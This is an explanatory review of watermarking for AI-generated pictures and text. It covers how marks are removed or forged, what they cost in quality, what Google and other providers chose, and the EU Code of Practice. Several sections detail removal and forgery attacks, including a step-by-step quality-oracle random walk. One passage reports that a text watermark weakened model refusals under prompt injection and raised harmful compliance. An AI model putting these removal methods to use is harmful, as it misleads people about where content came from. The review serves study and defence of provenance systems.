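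Zhang and colleagues report that their method greatly reduced the acceptance of forgeries for four marks, with little effect on picture quality. For genuine pictures, a large mask does little harm as long as the string is stable. If compression changes one bit in ten, a mask ratio of 95% adds 9.5% wrong signs, which Gaussian Shading can easily tolerate. But an attacker who scrambles half of the string destroys the mark without touching the noise. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes can fool a neural network, so the attacker might do this without visibly changing the scene. Zhang and colleagues keep their network private, which makes this harder, but they build it on a pretrained image encoder, and an attacker could practise on similar ones.

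The trade-off between forgery and removal also appears without any link to content. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CSGuard*, tie generation to a secret matrix A. In the later steps of generation, they adjust the model's running estimate z of the finished picture so that it satisfies Az = y, where y is a list of numbers computed from an earlier estimate. The adjustment is the smallest one that works:

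z′ = z − A⁺(Az − y),

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. The detector imposes the same condition during inversion. A forger who doesn't have the matrix recovers the noise less accurately, and the errors carry over into the forged picture.

This cut the success rate of forgeries made with a new prompt to 28%, from 100% for Gaussian Shading, and the detector still found every genuine mark. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/32, so the test probably used only 32 pictures. Lai and colleagues chose to apply the condition to 40% of the steps. Raising that share from 10% to 90% cut forgery success from 94% to almost zero, but it also cut detection of genuine marks from 100% to zero. The method remains weak against a forger who has the same model as the provider.

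### Does a recognisable subject keep the mark?

A single description of the whole picture misses small changes that matter. *Coherence-Preserving Semantic Injection*, an attack by some of the researchers behind SLICE, uses a language model to plan local edits that fit plausibly into the scene. *SLICE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SEAL still detected its mark in 81% of the pictures the attack had altered.

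SLICE splits the description into subject, environment, action and detail, and each part determines the noise in its own region of the grid. The detector describes the suspicious picture in the same four parts, reconstructs the noise, and counts matching positions in each region and overall. It reports an intact mark if every count is high enough, tampering if the overall count is high enough but a region's count is not, and no mark if the overall count is too low.

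With this rule, the success rate of the coherent edits fell to 19%. Gao and colleagues count an edit as successful if the detector still reports a mark, and in their theory a report of tampering also means a mark is present. If the experiment used the same definition, the detector found no mark in the other 81% of edited pictures. That is a good result against forgery, but it would also mean that a coherent local edit removes the mark about four times out of five.

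Gao and colleagues say that the mark can be recovered "as long as the core object remains visually recognizable" after an attack. Their example does not support this. An edit turns a picture of a girl in a yellow hat into one of a boy staring forward, and they compare both with an unrelated picture of a city at night. A region fails if it has fewer than 35 matches.

| Picture | Subject | Action | Detail | Environment |
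|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original girl | 133 | 90 | 111 | 152 |
| Boy instead of girl | 55 | 26 | 33 | 75 |
| Unrelated city | 8 | 2 | 18 | 7 |

The edit replaced the subject, yet the subject region passed, so the detector would report changes to the action and the detail but miss the most important change. The environment region also lost half of its matches, even though the edit had nothing to do with the environment. One reason may be that each description occupies a fixed part of the noise, wherever the subject stands in the picture. If the dog is on the right and the subject region is on the left, repainting the beach on the left damages the noise meant to represent the dog.

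The more serious problem is an attacker who preserves the subject, here the girl, and replaces everything else. At best, the subject region keeps its 133 matches and the other three regions fall to the level of the unrelated city, for a total of 160, less than a third of the original 486. Depending on the overall threshold, the detector would report either tampering or no mark, even though the girl is unchanged.

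Cropping and rescaling are even simpler. The girl is still recognisable afterwards, but SLICE's AUC dropped to 0.05. Gao and colleagues propose catching such pictures with forensic tools, which detected traces of rescaling with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.99. But people crop and rescale photographs all the time, so these traces are weak evidence that a picture is generated. The mark did survive rotation, compression, blur, noise and changes in brightness, with at least 94% accuracy for each.

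### Removal that goes too far

If an attack had erased every trace of the mark, the detector could not tell attacked pictures from unmarked ones, and the AUC would be 0.5. An AUC of 0.05 instead means that attacked pictures almost always score lower than unmarked ones. A detector can still use that difference, because reversing the ranking raises the AUC to 0.95.

Zhu and colleagues measured such values after Müller and colleagues' removal attack, which pushes the estimated noise towards its opposite. The AUC was 0.00 for Gaussian Shading, 0.01 for RingID, 0.06 for ZoDiac, another initial-noise mark, and 0.08 for ROBIN, which inserts its pattern partway through generation. None of these four marks had disappeared. SEAL's AUC was 0.51, close to chance, which indicates successful removal. SEAL only counts matching patches, and a patch pushed to its opposite fails to match just as a random one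 does, so reversing this detector's scores would not recover the mark.

Zhu and colleagues' own method, ISTS, combines a content-dependent mark with a test for both extremes. It first generates an unmarked picture and extracts its features with CLIP, a network that represents the content of pictures as vectors. It sorts the picture into one of several clusters of similar pictures, and the cluster determines at which step of generation and at which position it inserts a ring pattern like Tree-Ring's. The detector looks up the step and position from the features of the suspicious picture, inverts the picture to that step and computes

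d = min(average of |W − F|, average of |W + F|),

where W is the expected pattern and F is the Fourier transform of the recovered noise. A small d counts as a mark, so the detector recognises both the pattern and its opposite.

After the removal attack, ISTS had an AUC of 0.82, the best of the eight methods tested. At a 1% false-positive rate, its detector found only 18% of the marks, too few to be useful to a provider, although the other seven methods found at most 1%. Zhu and colleagues also switched off one component at a time to see what each one contributes. In the table, higher numbers are better for removal and lower numbers are better for forgery.

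| Version | Removal by reversing the noise | Forgery by copying the noise | Forgery by averaging many pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Same position for every picture | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Same step for every picture | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary one-sided test | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The clearest figures on what content dependence adds suggest that choosing the position from the content helps mainly against forgery. Most of the protection against removal came from the two-sided test, which does not depend on the content and would also work for many fixed patterns. An attacker can still defeat that test by stopping halfway.

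### Why text is different

Text marks such as the red-green scheme and SynthID-Text depend on content. The preceding words determine which word choices count toward the mark, so changing one word also disrupts the checks on the words after it. *SIMKEY* (Kodama, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) uses the meaning of the preceding words instead of the words themselves. It turns the last eight tokens into a vector and records which side of each of four random planes the vector lies on, much as SEAL does. The resulting bits seed the mark. To keep similar passages from using the same seed every time, the software picks one of four sets of planes at random for each token, and the detector tries all four.

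Kodama and colleagues combined this method with SynthID-Text and two other marks, ExpMin and WaterMax. ExpMin makes the random draw of each word depend on the key without changing the word's probabilities. WaterMax generates several versions of a passage and keeps the one with the strongest signal. The table shows detection on 80 marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, first with a seed from the exact words and then with a seed from their meaning.

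| Edit | SynthID-Text | ExpMin | WaterMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens replaced by plausible alternatives | 29% → 80% | 6% → 33% | 1% → 38% |
| Text translated into French and back | 63% → 69% | 11% → 50% | 1% → 30% |
| 30 tokens replaced at random | 23% → 14% | 1% → 4% | 1% → 5% |

Linking a mark to meaning makes removal harder in text, where it replaces a more fragile link to the exact words. In images, it replaces a fixed pattern that doesn't depend on the content, which adds a new way for the mark to fail. A text mark still lies in the choice of words, though. Kodama and colleagues point out that replacing a word with a synonym can destroy that word's evidence of the mark, even if the detector recovers the right seed.

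Kodama and colleagues regard the loss of the mark after random replacements as desirable, because harmful additions should not inherit it. But seeds based on exact words lost the mark about as often, so this result does not show that tying the mark to content gives special protection against forgery. An attacker would be more likely to insert one false sentence into a long marked text than to scatter random words. Each seed depends on only eight tokens, so the insertion would disturb only the checks within it and just after it, and the rest of the text would still point to the provider.

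Using more preceding words to determine the seed makes a mark harder to forge but easier to remove. A forger can collect many marked texts and count which words the model favours after each combination of preceding words. Longer combinations each occur less often, so the forger needs many more texts. But a paraphrase is more likely to change at least one word in a longer combination. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (Shen, Huang and Wan, 2025) measured both effects on red-green marks. The forger had 30,000 marked responses, and the detector's false-positive rate was 0.1% in the forgery test and 1% in the paraphrase test.

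| Mark | Forged texts accepted | Marks found after paraphrase by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Red-green, window of 3 | 98% | 83% |
| Red-green, window of 4 | 85% | 74% |
| Red-green, window of 6 | 13% | 53% |
| SEEK, window of 6 | 10% | 81% |

The red-green variant in this test gives every word in the window a number and uses the smallest number as the seed. With tens of thousands of possible numbers, usually only one word has the smallest, so changing that word breaks the check. SEEK, the method of Shen and colleagues, uses only six numbers and splits the vocabulary into six parts. The green list for part 3, for instance, depends only on whether any word in the window has the number 3. If two words have it, an attacker has to change both. SEEK therefore recovers most of the resistance to paraphrase that was lost with the longer window.

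The gain may shrink once forgers adapt. Each part of the vocabulary has only two possible green lists, one for when its number occurs in the window and one for when it doesn't. A forger who knows the design could try to learn which number each word has and whether it is green in each case, which should take far fewer texts than counting combinations of six words. Shen and colleagues tested a general counting attack and an attack that trains a small model on marked text, but neither was designed to exploit this structure.

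### Matching the picture itself

The picture itself can also be the evidence, without a hidden signal. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) propose this in *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* for people who want to prove that they generated a picture. An author registers a public identifier. A public hash function combines it with the prompt, the model settings and some random bits to produce the seed for the starting noise. The author keeps these settings, which don't have to be secret.

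If somebody else later uses the picture, the author submits the settings to an adjudicator. Software generates the original again and measures its similarity to the disputed picture in the compressed form that diffusion models use. It then estimates q, the probability that a picture from a random seed would be at least as similar. A compressed copy and a version that largely overlapped with the original both gave a q of at most 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. Lee and colleagues report that q can also be this low after added noise, rotation or rescaling, and regeneration.

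Nobody can generate 10¹⁵ pictures to check such a number directly, so Lee and colleagues assume that extreme similarity scores become rarer at a certain minimum rate, and estimate the rate from a modest sample. They give theoretical reasons for the assumption and check a related condition on the compressed pictures. A judge must also decide whether the submitted settings are reasonable, because a generator isn't designed to prevent people from searching for settings that reproduce an existing picture.

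In this scheme there is no signal to remove. To erase the evidence, an attacker has to change the picture until it no longer resembles the original, which is the loss that binding is supposed to impose. Regenerating the picture does not remove the evidence if the scene stays the same.

The protection works only if the author comes forward, and a person who passes off a generated picture as a photograph has no reason to. A provider could keep the settings of every picture it generates, but, as with stored texts, it would have to find the right record among millions. The scheme doesn't prevent false blame either. It uses no secret, so anyone can compute seeds for someone else's identifier and generate an offensive picture with them. So a match can support an author's own claim, but it can't prove that a particular person made the picture.

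## What does a harder-to-remove mark cost in quality, and what have providers chosen?

A mark's drawbacks affect every output, whether or not anyone tries to remove the mark. Marks that are harder to remove usually lower quality more or take more computation. StegaStamp survives removal attempts better than fainter marks but visibly blurs pictures, and a sentence-level mark may require generating dozens of candidates for each sentence delivered. Providers compete on the quality of their output, so even a small loss can decide which mark they use. The size of the loss they find depends on how they measure it.

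### Measuring quality

For marks added to finished pictures, the usual measure is PSNR, the similarity score in decibels that most image tests report. Its formula is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the average squared difference between the two pictures and pixel values run from 0 to 255. At 40 dB a typical pixel is off by about 2.5 levels, at 30 dB by 8 and at 20 dB by 25. The formula needs an unmarked original, which an initial-noise mark doesn't have.

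FID compares two collections of pictures instead. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. From these lists, researchers compute the average μ of each collection and a table Σ of how the numbers vary together:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of the table. The first term grows when the collections differ on average, and the second when they vary in different ways. A varied set of prompts can hide a loss of variety within each prompt. This happened when Gunn and colleagues reused one Gaussian Shading key. FID on photo captions barely rose, although pictures from the same prompt became noticeably more alike.

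Google relies mainly on human raters to measure how much its mark degrades pictures. In *SynthID-Image*, which describes the system that marks all of Google's AI-generated pictures, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) consider automated metrics too unreliable for anything except guiding development. The raters look for visible faults, mostly in pictures chosen because they are hard to mark invisibly. The loss in quality is the difference between the fault rates of marked and unmarked pictures.

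Such studies have to be large. If raters find faults in 5% of unmarked pictures and 6% of marked ones, a study needs about 4,000 pictures of each kind to separate the two rates by two standard errors. A difference of one percentage point would still matter to Google, because in ten billion pictures it would mean 100 million more with faults.

For text, researchers use ratings, accuracy on tasks with known answers, and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to another model:

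perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the other model gives to the i-th of N tokens. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. A single wrong fact barely changes it. If one token in a 200-token text drops from a probability of 50% to 5%, perplexity rises from 10 to about 10.1. A wrong date can therefore escape a perplexity test altogether, and only a task with a known answer will reveal it.

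### What a distortion-free mark promises

A distortion-free mark leaves the probability of each output unchanged when one averages over all possible keys. If P(x) is the probability that the unmarked model writes the text x, and Pₖ(x) is its probability with key k, then

average of Pₖ(x) over all keys k = P(x).

Someone who sees one response and doesn't have the key has no statistical reason to prefer the unmarked model. But a provider uses one key, or a few, for millions of responses, and under the formula each key can strongly favour some outputs.

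The effect shows up when a user asks the same question several times. Take a point where two words are equally likely. Without a mark, two responses have the same word there half of the time. After one round of SynthID-Text's tournament, if the two words have different scores, one of them has a 75% chance of being written, so two responses agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. Later rounds may favour either word, but after the usual 30 rounds one word is nearly always much more likely than the other, and on average two responses would agree well over 90% of the time. SynthID-Text skips the mark when the same preceding words recur within a text, but still applies it when they recur in separate responses to the same prompt.

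A provider can restore some variety by switching among several keys, but this makes the mark harder to detect. With 100 keys, the detector must run 100 tests, and each can give a false alarm. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%, the threshold for each test must rise from about z = 2.3 to 3.7, so detection takes roughly two and a half times as much text.

The guarantee also covers probabilities, not the content of a particular response. *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* gives examples of SynthID-Text and another distortion-free mark changing the meaning of what a Llama 2 model wrote. These examples are weak evidence of damage, because an unmarked model that draws its words at random will also write something different the second time.

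*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) uses a control that deals with this problem. For each of 500 open-ended questions, two open models generated one marked and one unmarked response from the same random seed, and a second unmarked response from another seed. The difference between the two unmarked responses shows how much ordinary runs vary, which is the baseline for judging the mark's effect. With SynthID-Text in its distortion-free setting, the prose of both models stayed within all of the paper's quality limits. Both models are small, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. No provider has released matched outputs from a large commercial model, and users can't produce their own because they can't switch the mark off.

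### Live ratings and ordinary use

In the largest test of quality, Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of Google Gemini requests to a model with SynthID-Text and compared how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down with and without the mark. Across nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the mark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Both differences were within the range of chance.

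This is strong evidence that the average chatbot user does not notice the mark, but much weaker evidence about rare kinds of request. If the mark doubled the thumbs-down rate from 1% to 2% in one request out of 100, the overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.01%, too small a rise to detect even in a test of this size. Users also rate one response at a time, so they would hardly notice a loss of variety, and they often can't tell that a figure is wrong.

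*EntroBench* (Qin, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests different kinds of request separately, covering seven tasks at three levels of entropy. It compares eight marking methods, each with tuned settings. Tuning matters because most methods have a strength setting, and a method can look gentle or robust simply because it was set low or high. No method performed consistently at all three levels. Marks that were easier to detect reduced output quality more, and the size of the loss depended on both the task and the entropy.

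The pattern agrees with the accuracy losses that Ye and colleagues measured on names and figures. It also means that a provider that uses one setting for all requests will probably mark some outputs too weakly to detect and others strongly enough to reduce their quality. A provider could adjust the strength to the task, but a detector usually has no information about the task that produced a text.

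Qin and colleagues also found that common edits by users who weren't trying to hide anything substantially weakened the marks. Someone who shortens an AI-written email and fixes its tone may therefore remove the mark by accident. Such edits often improve the text for the user, which weakens any argument that the mark's survival depends on how much an attacker is willing to damage the text.

### Refusals and tool calls

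In September 2026, Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* reported a cost that ratings of ordinary prose would miss. In tests on six models, SynthID-Text changed how often the models called software tools correctly. It also weakened their refusals under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. On some models, the mark changed behaviour more than changing the temperature did. Blanco's *Watermarking IA* (2026) gives some of the figures. For Gemma-3-27b, the share of changed behaviour rose from 6.0% to 23.5% under prompt injection, and compliance with harmful requests rose by as much as 12.5 percentage points.

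A high rate of changed behaviour is not surprising, since a different random draw also changes borderline decisions. A net rise in harmful compliance is harder to explain if the mark keeps average probabilities the same. Using a single key may be the cause. Whether a model refuses often depends on its first few words, and in many systems those words follow the same formatting tokens in every conversation, so a mark with one key could favour the same opening each time.

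Suppose a model would refuse a certain request 80% of the time, and its first word determines whether it refuses. If the refusing word scores 1 in a tournament round and the complying word scores 0, the refusal rate rises to 1 − 0.2² = 96%. If the scores are reversed, it falls to 0.8² = 64%. The average of the two is still 80%, but a provider whose key happens to favour compliance has a less safe model for as long as it uses that key. Over many rounds, the refusal rate would on average move further from 80%.

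Under this explanation, the rise in compliance would be specific to a particular key, and other keys would make the same models refuse more often. Repeating the tests with many keys would check this. If the explanation is right, the provider can easily fix the problem by leaving the first few words of each response unmarked, which takes away very little of the detector's evidence, or by measuring refusal rates under a new key before using it. If compliance rises under most keys, something else must be the cause, perhaps how the software implements the mark, and the guarantee would not hold for the system people use.

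### Why Google marks finished pictures

SynthID-Image marks finished pictures. One neural network, the encoder, adds a faint signal, and another, the decoder, checks for it. The encoder doesn't depend on which model produced the picture, so Google can use one system for all its generators and replace a generator without designing a new mark. By the time Gowal and colleagues described it, Google had used it on more than ten billion pictures and video frames.

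The choice gives up the main strength of initial-noise marks, which is that they don't have to be faint. Gowal and colleagues describe a trade-off between quality, robustness and payload, the number of bits the mark holds. A provider that accepted visible marks could easily have both robustness and a large payload. Product teams want to show their best pictures, so quality takes priority.

In return, Google avoids the loss of variety that Gunn and colleagues found with initial-noise marks that use a fixed key, because marking each finished picture separately cannot make the generator's pictures more alike. It can still damage individual pictures, so the human studies are necessary.

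Speed is another reason to choose this design. Gowal and colleagues want the encoder to add less than 10% to the time it takes to generate a picture. They expect the decoder to run far more often than the encoder, because social networks, search engines and companies that collect training data may want to check most of the pictures on the web. Initial-noise marks are poorly suited to checking that many pictures, because reading one usually means running a diffusion model backwards.

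Gowal and colleagues also tested SynthID-O, a variant for outside partners, against other marks that are added to finished pictures. With the detector set to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, SynthID-O had the fewest visible faults and the fewest missed marks after ordinary changes such as compression. This was Google's comparison of its own product. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security against deliberate attacks impossible, and try to make the main attacks difficult and resource-intensive, partly by limiting who can query the detector. In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can remove the SynthID-Image mark while keeping the picture's visual quality high.

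Other companies are also adopting SynthID. PPC Land (2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's SynthID partners, and Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude. Neither SynthID-Image nor SynthID-Text puts its signal in the main subject of a picture or the meaning of a sentence. Both favour low cost and invisible marking for every user over resistance to the few who attack the mark.

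### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The technical solution must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

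The details are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the law. By 18 November the Commission had listed 103 signatories to the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google signed with reservations and warned that too many overlapping labels could make it harder for people to find the context they need.

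For pictures, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, signatories must use at least two marks, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The Code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the description. Plain text, such as a chat response, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark. According to the Code, text marks are less reliable than others, so providers may restrict text detectors to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Other detectors must generally be free and open to anyone who may encounter the content.

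Providers may also store features of their output (fingerprinting) or the output itself (logging) and match suspicious content against the store, but neither is sufficient without the required marks. Providers that use these methods may store only outputs, and must give users control over what is logged and for how long. These conditions limit the retrieval method that Krishna and colleagues proposed. If many users choose short storage periods, the provider will have nothing to match their old texts against.

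Providers also have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. One option is to put a publicly readable signpost in the content that indicates which company's detector to use. An attacker can read the signpost too, and so can check whether an edit has destroyed it. The attacker still can't tell from this whether the secret mark has survived, but without the signpost, a checker may never run the right detector.

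### Does the Code reward binding?

The Code requires a watermark that is "difficult for it to be separated from the content". This doesn't require binding the mark to the valuable part of the content, because the glossary ties the watermark to the content's digital representation, such as pixels or audio samples. A signal spread evenly over the dog and the beach meets that definition as well as one in the dog alone.

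Under the Code's robustness rules, marks must withstand typical processing as far as is technically feasible. This includes compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, and printing followed by scanning, and for text it includes word substitution, paraphrase and repeated translation. Researchers usually treat paraphrase as an attack, but under the Code it is typical processing. In tests by Gumma and colleagues, SynthID-Text marks rarely survived a full rewrite, whereas sentence marks that ignore order usually did, so the rule gives providers some reason to base marks more on meaning. But sentence marks multiply the cost of generation, and the law allows providers to do less because of cost.

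For deliberate attacks, the Code has a looser rule. Providers must assess how well their marks resist copying, removal, regeneration and modification, but they decide which attacks are plausible. They are judged on whether their systems can verify that nobody has tampered with the mark or changed it to misrepresent the content's origin. This rule suits content-dependent marks, which reveal that somebody has copied a mark from one picture to another. But those marks often do worse under cropping and blurring, which the stricter rule covers. A provider that wanted to do well under both rules would need two marks, or a detector that separately reports whether the mark's noise is present and whether it fits the content.

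Another provision discourages placing marks in the subject, because it requires detection to survive local changes. The Code's example is a user who blurs faces for privacy before checking a picture, which would erase a mark confined to the face. The safest way to meet the rule is to spread the mark over the whole picture, but an attacker can then keep the face and replace everything around it.

The Code also has no measure of how much an attack damages the content. Providers measure robustness with the same error rates they use for untouched content, so a mark that fails only once a picture is ruined can count as the same failure as one that disappears with no visible change. A provider that made its mark harder to remove without damaging the content would get no credit unless its detection rate also rose. A better test would count only attacks that leave the content useful, as Diaa and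 colleagues did for text.

The Code's "quality requirements" are effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability. The Code has no measure of whether a mark makes answers less accurate, pictures less varied or refusals less dependable. Its only direct limit on harm to the output is that the watermark must be imperceptible. A biased text mark that occasionally changes a date could satisfy that limit, because the reader would see only a fluent sentence. For now, competition between providers protects output quality more than the Code does.

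### When metadata and watermark disagree

Two layers of marking help when one is lost, but they can contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, produced such cases without breaking any cryptography. They generated 500 pictures, embedded a 256-bit watermark in each, and attached validly signed C2PA notes that described the pictures as the work of an ordinary photo editor. The notes left out the field that declares AI generation, which is optional in the C2PA standard. A program that checks only the signature therefore finds nothing wrong, even though the watermark identifies the picture as AI-generated.

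| Signed note | AI watermark | What Nemecek and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None, or invalid | Not found | No evidence either way |
| None, or invalid | Found | Evidence of AI origin, with no history |
| Valid | Not found | The note is the only evidence |
| Valid, declares AI | Found | The two layers agree |
| Valid, does not mention AI | Found | The two layers contradict each other |

They proposed a check that reads both layers and compares them. It classified all 3,500 test pictures correctly, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped slightly or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The detector required 75% of the bits to match. For a 256-bit mark, a threshold of about 65% would keep false alarms below one in a million, so a provider could lower it and catch more damaged marks.

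The check works only if the watermark survives. An attacker who removes the mark and then signs the picture produces the case in the third row, where the note is valid and no watermark contradicts it. Removing a picture's watermark is therefore more useful to an attacker when people trust signed notes. Nemecek and colleagues tested only mild changes, and they signed the notes with a certificate they made themselves, so their experiment does not show how easily a forger could get one that platforms trust.

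A contradiction also doesn't show which layer is wrong. If a forger used Müller and colleagues' method to put a generator's mark on a news photograph with an honest note from the camera, the photograph would fall in the last row of the table, along with AI pictures that have misleading notes. A platform that always believed the watermark would label the real photograph as fake. Content-dependent marks could help, because a mark that doesn't fit the scene suggests forgery, while one that fits suggests that the note left something out.

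Under the Code, detection results must indicate whether they rest on metadata or on a watermark, as far as technically feasible. Providers must also try to preserve metadata on material users feed into their systems. The Code's section for providers has no rule for whether metadata or the watermark prevails when they conflict, so each platform has to decide for itself.

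## Is there a proof that every mark can be removed without loss?

Providers have mostly chosen marks that barely affect quality. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that suggests an attacker can remove any such mark without lowering quality either. The theorem applies to generated content of any kind, wherever the provider has put the mark, whereas Zhao and colleagues' theorem on regeneration covers only marks that change a picture slightly. The newer proof assumes that the attacker has one tool for judging outputs and another for making small changes to them. It also measures quality by how well an output answers the prompt, so an attack can succeed even if it changes what the output says.

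The theorem is about what Zhang and colleagues call strong marks. A mark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. A weak mark only has to survive certain changes, such as edits to a limited number of words.

### Why an equally good unmarked answer exists

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally good answers. To mark text without lowering its quality, the provider has to use the key to choose among these. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% flags any given answer under at most 1% of the possible keys. So, averaged over keys, at most 10 of the 1,000 answers count as marked, and at least 990 equally good ones don't. The provider can't raise the marked share without also flagging more text that people wrote themselves.

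The same arithmetic applies whether the key determines words, whole sentences or the initial noise of a picture. It also applies to distortion-free marks, because each key still makes some answers more likely than others. If a prompt has only one good answer, the attacker has no other good answer to switch to, but the provider also has no alternatives to choose among to embed a mark. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a set of linear equations whose solution must follow a fixed format.

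They also describe a thought experiment in which the attacker uses the prompt to leave no room for a mark. If a request has N good answers, the attacker adds a condition that only one text in N meets by chance, such as a particular range of hash values. On average one good answer is left, so a model that finds it has no other answers to choose from when embedding a mark. In November 2023, models could not compute even simple hashes. The attack also needs a model that can search beyond its usual choices, because one that only generates marked candidates and tests them would often miss the single answer.

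### Finding one without the key

An attacker without the key can't tell which answers are unmarked. Zhang and colleagues show that this doesn't matter if the attacker has two "oracles", a term for a tool that answers questions on request. The quality oracle takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1. The perturbation oracle makes a small random change, for instance by refilling a short gap in a text or repainting a patch of a picture. It may often spoil the output, as long as the quality holds up with at least some fixed probability ε_pert. The attack then works as follows:

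1. The attacker scores the marked output and notes its quality q.
2. The perturbation oracle proposes a changed version.
3. If the new version scores at least q, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise the attacker goes back to the previous version and tries again.
4. After a set number of accepted changes, the attacker stops.

The attacker never consults the detector and doesn't need to know which kind of mark the provider used.

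Zhang and colleagues model the attack as a random walk on a graph. Each point is a possible answer with a quality of at least q, and a line joins two points if a single perturbation can turn one into the other. The walk must be able to reach every point from every other, and it must not be locked into a regular cycle. If both conditions hold, the final position of a long enough walk does not depend on where it started. It depends only on the two oracles, neither of which has anything to do with the key, so the detector flags the final answer no more often than it would flag an unrelated text.

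The theorem puts the attacker's chance of success at about

(1 − ε_pos) / 2,

where ε_pos is the detector's false-positive rate. At 1% false positives, that is 49.5%. The factor of one half arises because the theorem assumes a well-connected graph only for quality levels from the median upwards, so it says nothing about marked outputs of below-average quality. If the graph is also connected at lower levels, the chance approaches 99%. The number of attempts is proportional to t/ε_pert, where t is the mixing time, the number of steps the walk needs to forget its starting point.

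The theorem does not limit t. If the walk needs a trillion steps before its position no longer depends on where it started, the attack still works in theory, but nobody could carry it out.

The other difficulty is that the graph has to be connected even at the highest quality levels. The better the marked output, the fewer outputs are at least as good, and the harder it is to get from one to another in small steps. The condition is therefore least plausible for the most valuable outputs, such as an unusually good poem. An attacker who accepts a slight loss of quality can move through more outputs.

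### A 200-word example

An attacker can usually stop long before the walk has forgotten its start. Take the text of 200 words from the coin-toss example, with 130 heads and a z-score of 4.2. At each step the attacker picks one word at random and redraws it without the key, so the new word is heads half of the time. The chance that a given word escapes all of the first 200 steps is

(1 − 1/200)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

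About 37% of the 30 surplus heads remain, which leaves the text with about 111 heads:

z = (111 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 1.6.

This is below the 117 heads that the detector requires at a 1% false positive rate, although about one in five attacked texts would still reach 117 by chance.

Many text marks fade faster, because the preceding words determine which words count as heads. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, calculate how many of the detector's checks survive if an editor replaces a share δ of the words at random and each check also depends on the h words before it:

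ρ = (1 − δ)^(h+1).

The table applies this to the example.

| What each check depends on | Checks intact after 200 steps | Average z-score after 200 steps | Steps until the average text falls to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 37% | 1.6 | about 113 |
| The word and the one before it (original red-green marking) | 13% | 0.6 | about 57 |
| The word and the four before it (SynthID-Text) | under 1% | 0.0 | about 22 |

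The example makes the attack look easier than it is, because real words constrain their neighbours and a redraw often brings back the original word. Rejected changes also take time. If one proposal in five passes the quality check, 200 accepted changes take about 1,000 attempts. Even in this idealised case, it takes about 1,060 steps before only one original word is left on average, but the detector stops finding the mark long before then.

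### What the first experiments removed

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 200-token news texts from Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. At each step, T5-XL, a weaker model, hid a short passage and filled the gap. The quality oracle was a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and GPT-3.5 checked for errors the reward model had missed. GPT-4 then compared each attacked text with its original. A strong preference for the attacked version scored 1, a strong preference for the original scored −1, and anything else scored 0.

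| Mark | z-score before | z-score after | GPT-4's average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram, a red-green mark with one fixed list | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP, a distortion-free mark | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

The loss of quality looks small, but the score counted slight preferences as 0, so it could miss a modest decline in most of the texts. The threshold was also lenient, because Zhang and colleagues ran the walk until the average z-score fell below 1.645, the level for 5% false positives. The red-green texts averaged 1.6, so the detector would probably still flag close to half of them at that level, though far fewer at 1%. If the final texts had no longer depended on the starting texts, the average would have been zero, so these walks weakened the marks without completing the process that the theorem describes.

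One control experiment supports the idea that a weak editor is enough to remove a mark. When T5-XL wrote 40 texts on its own, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version every time. T5-XL could still remove the mark from Llama's texts, as long as another model rejected its bad edits.

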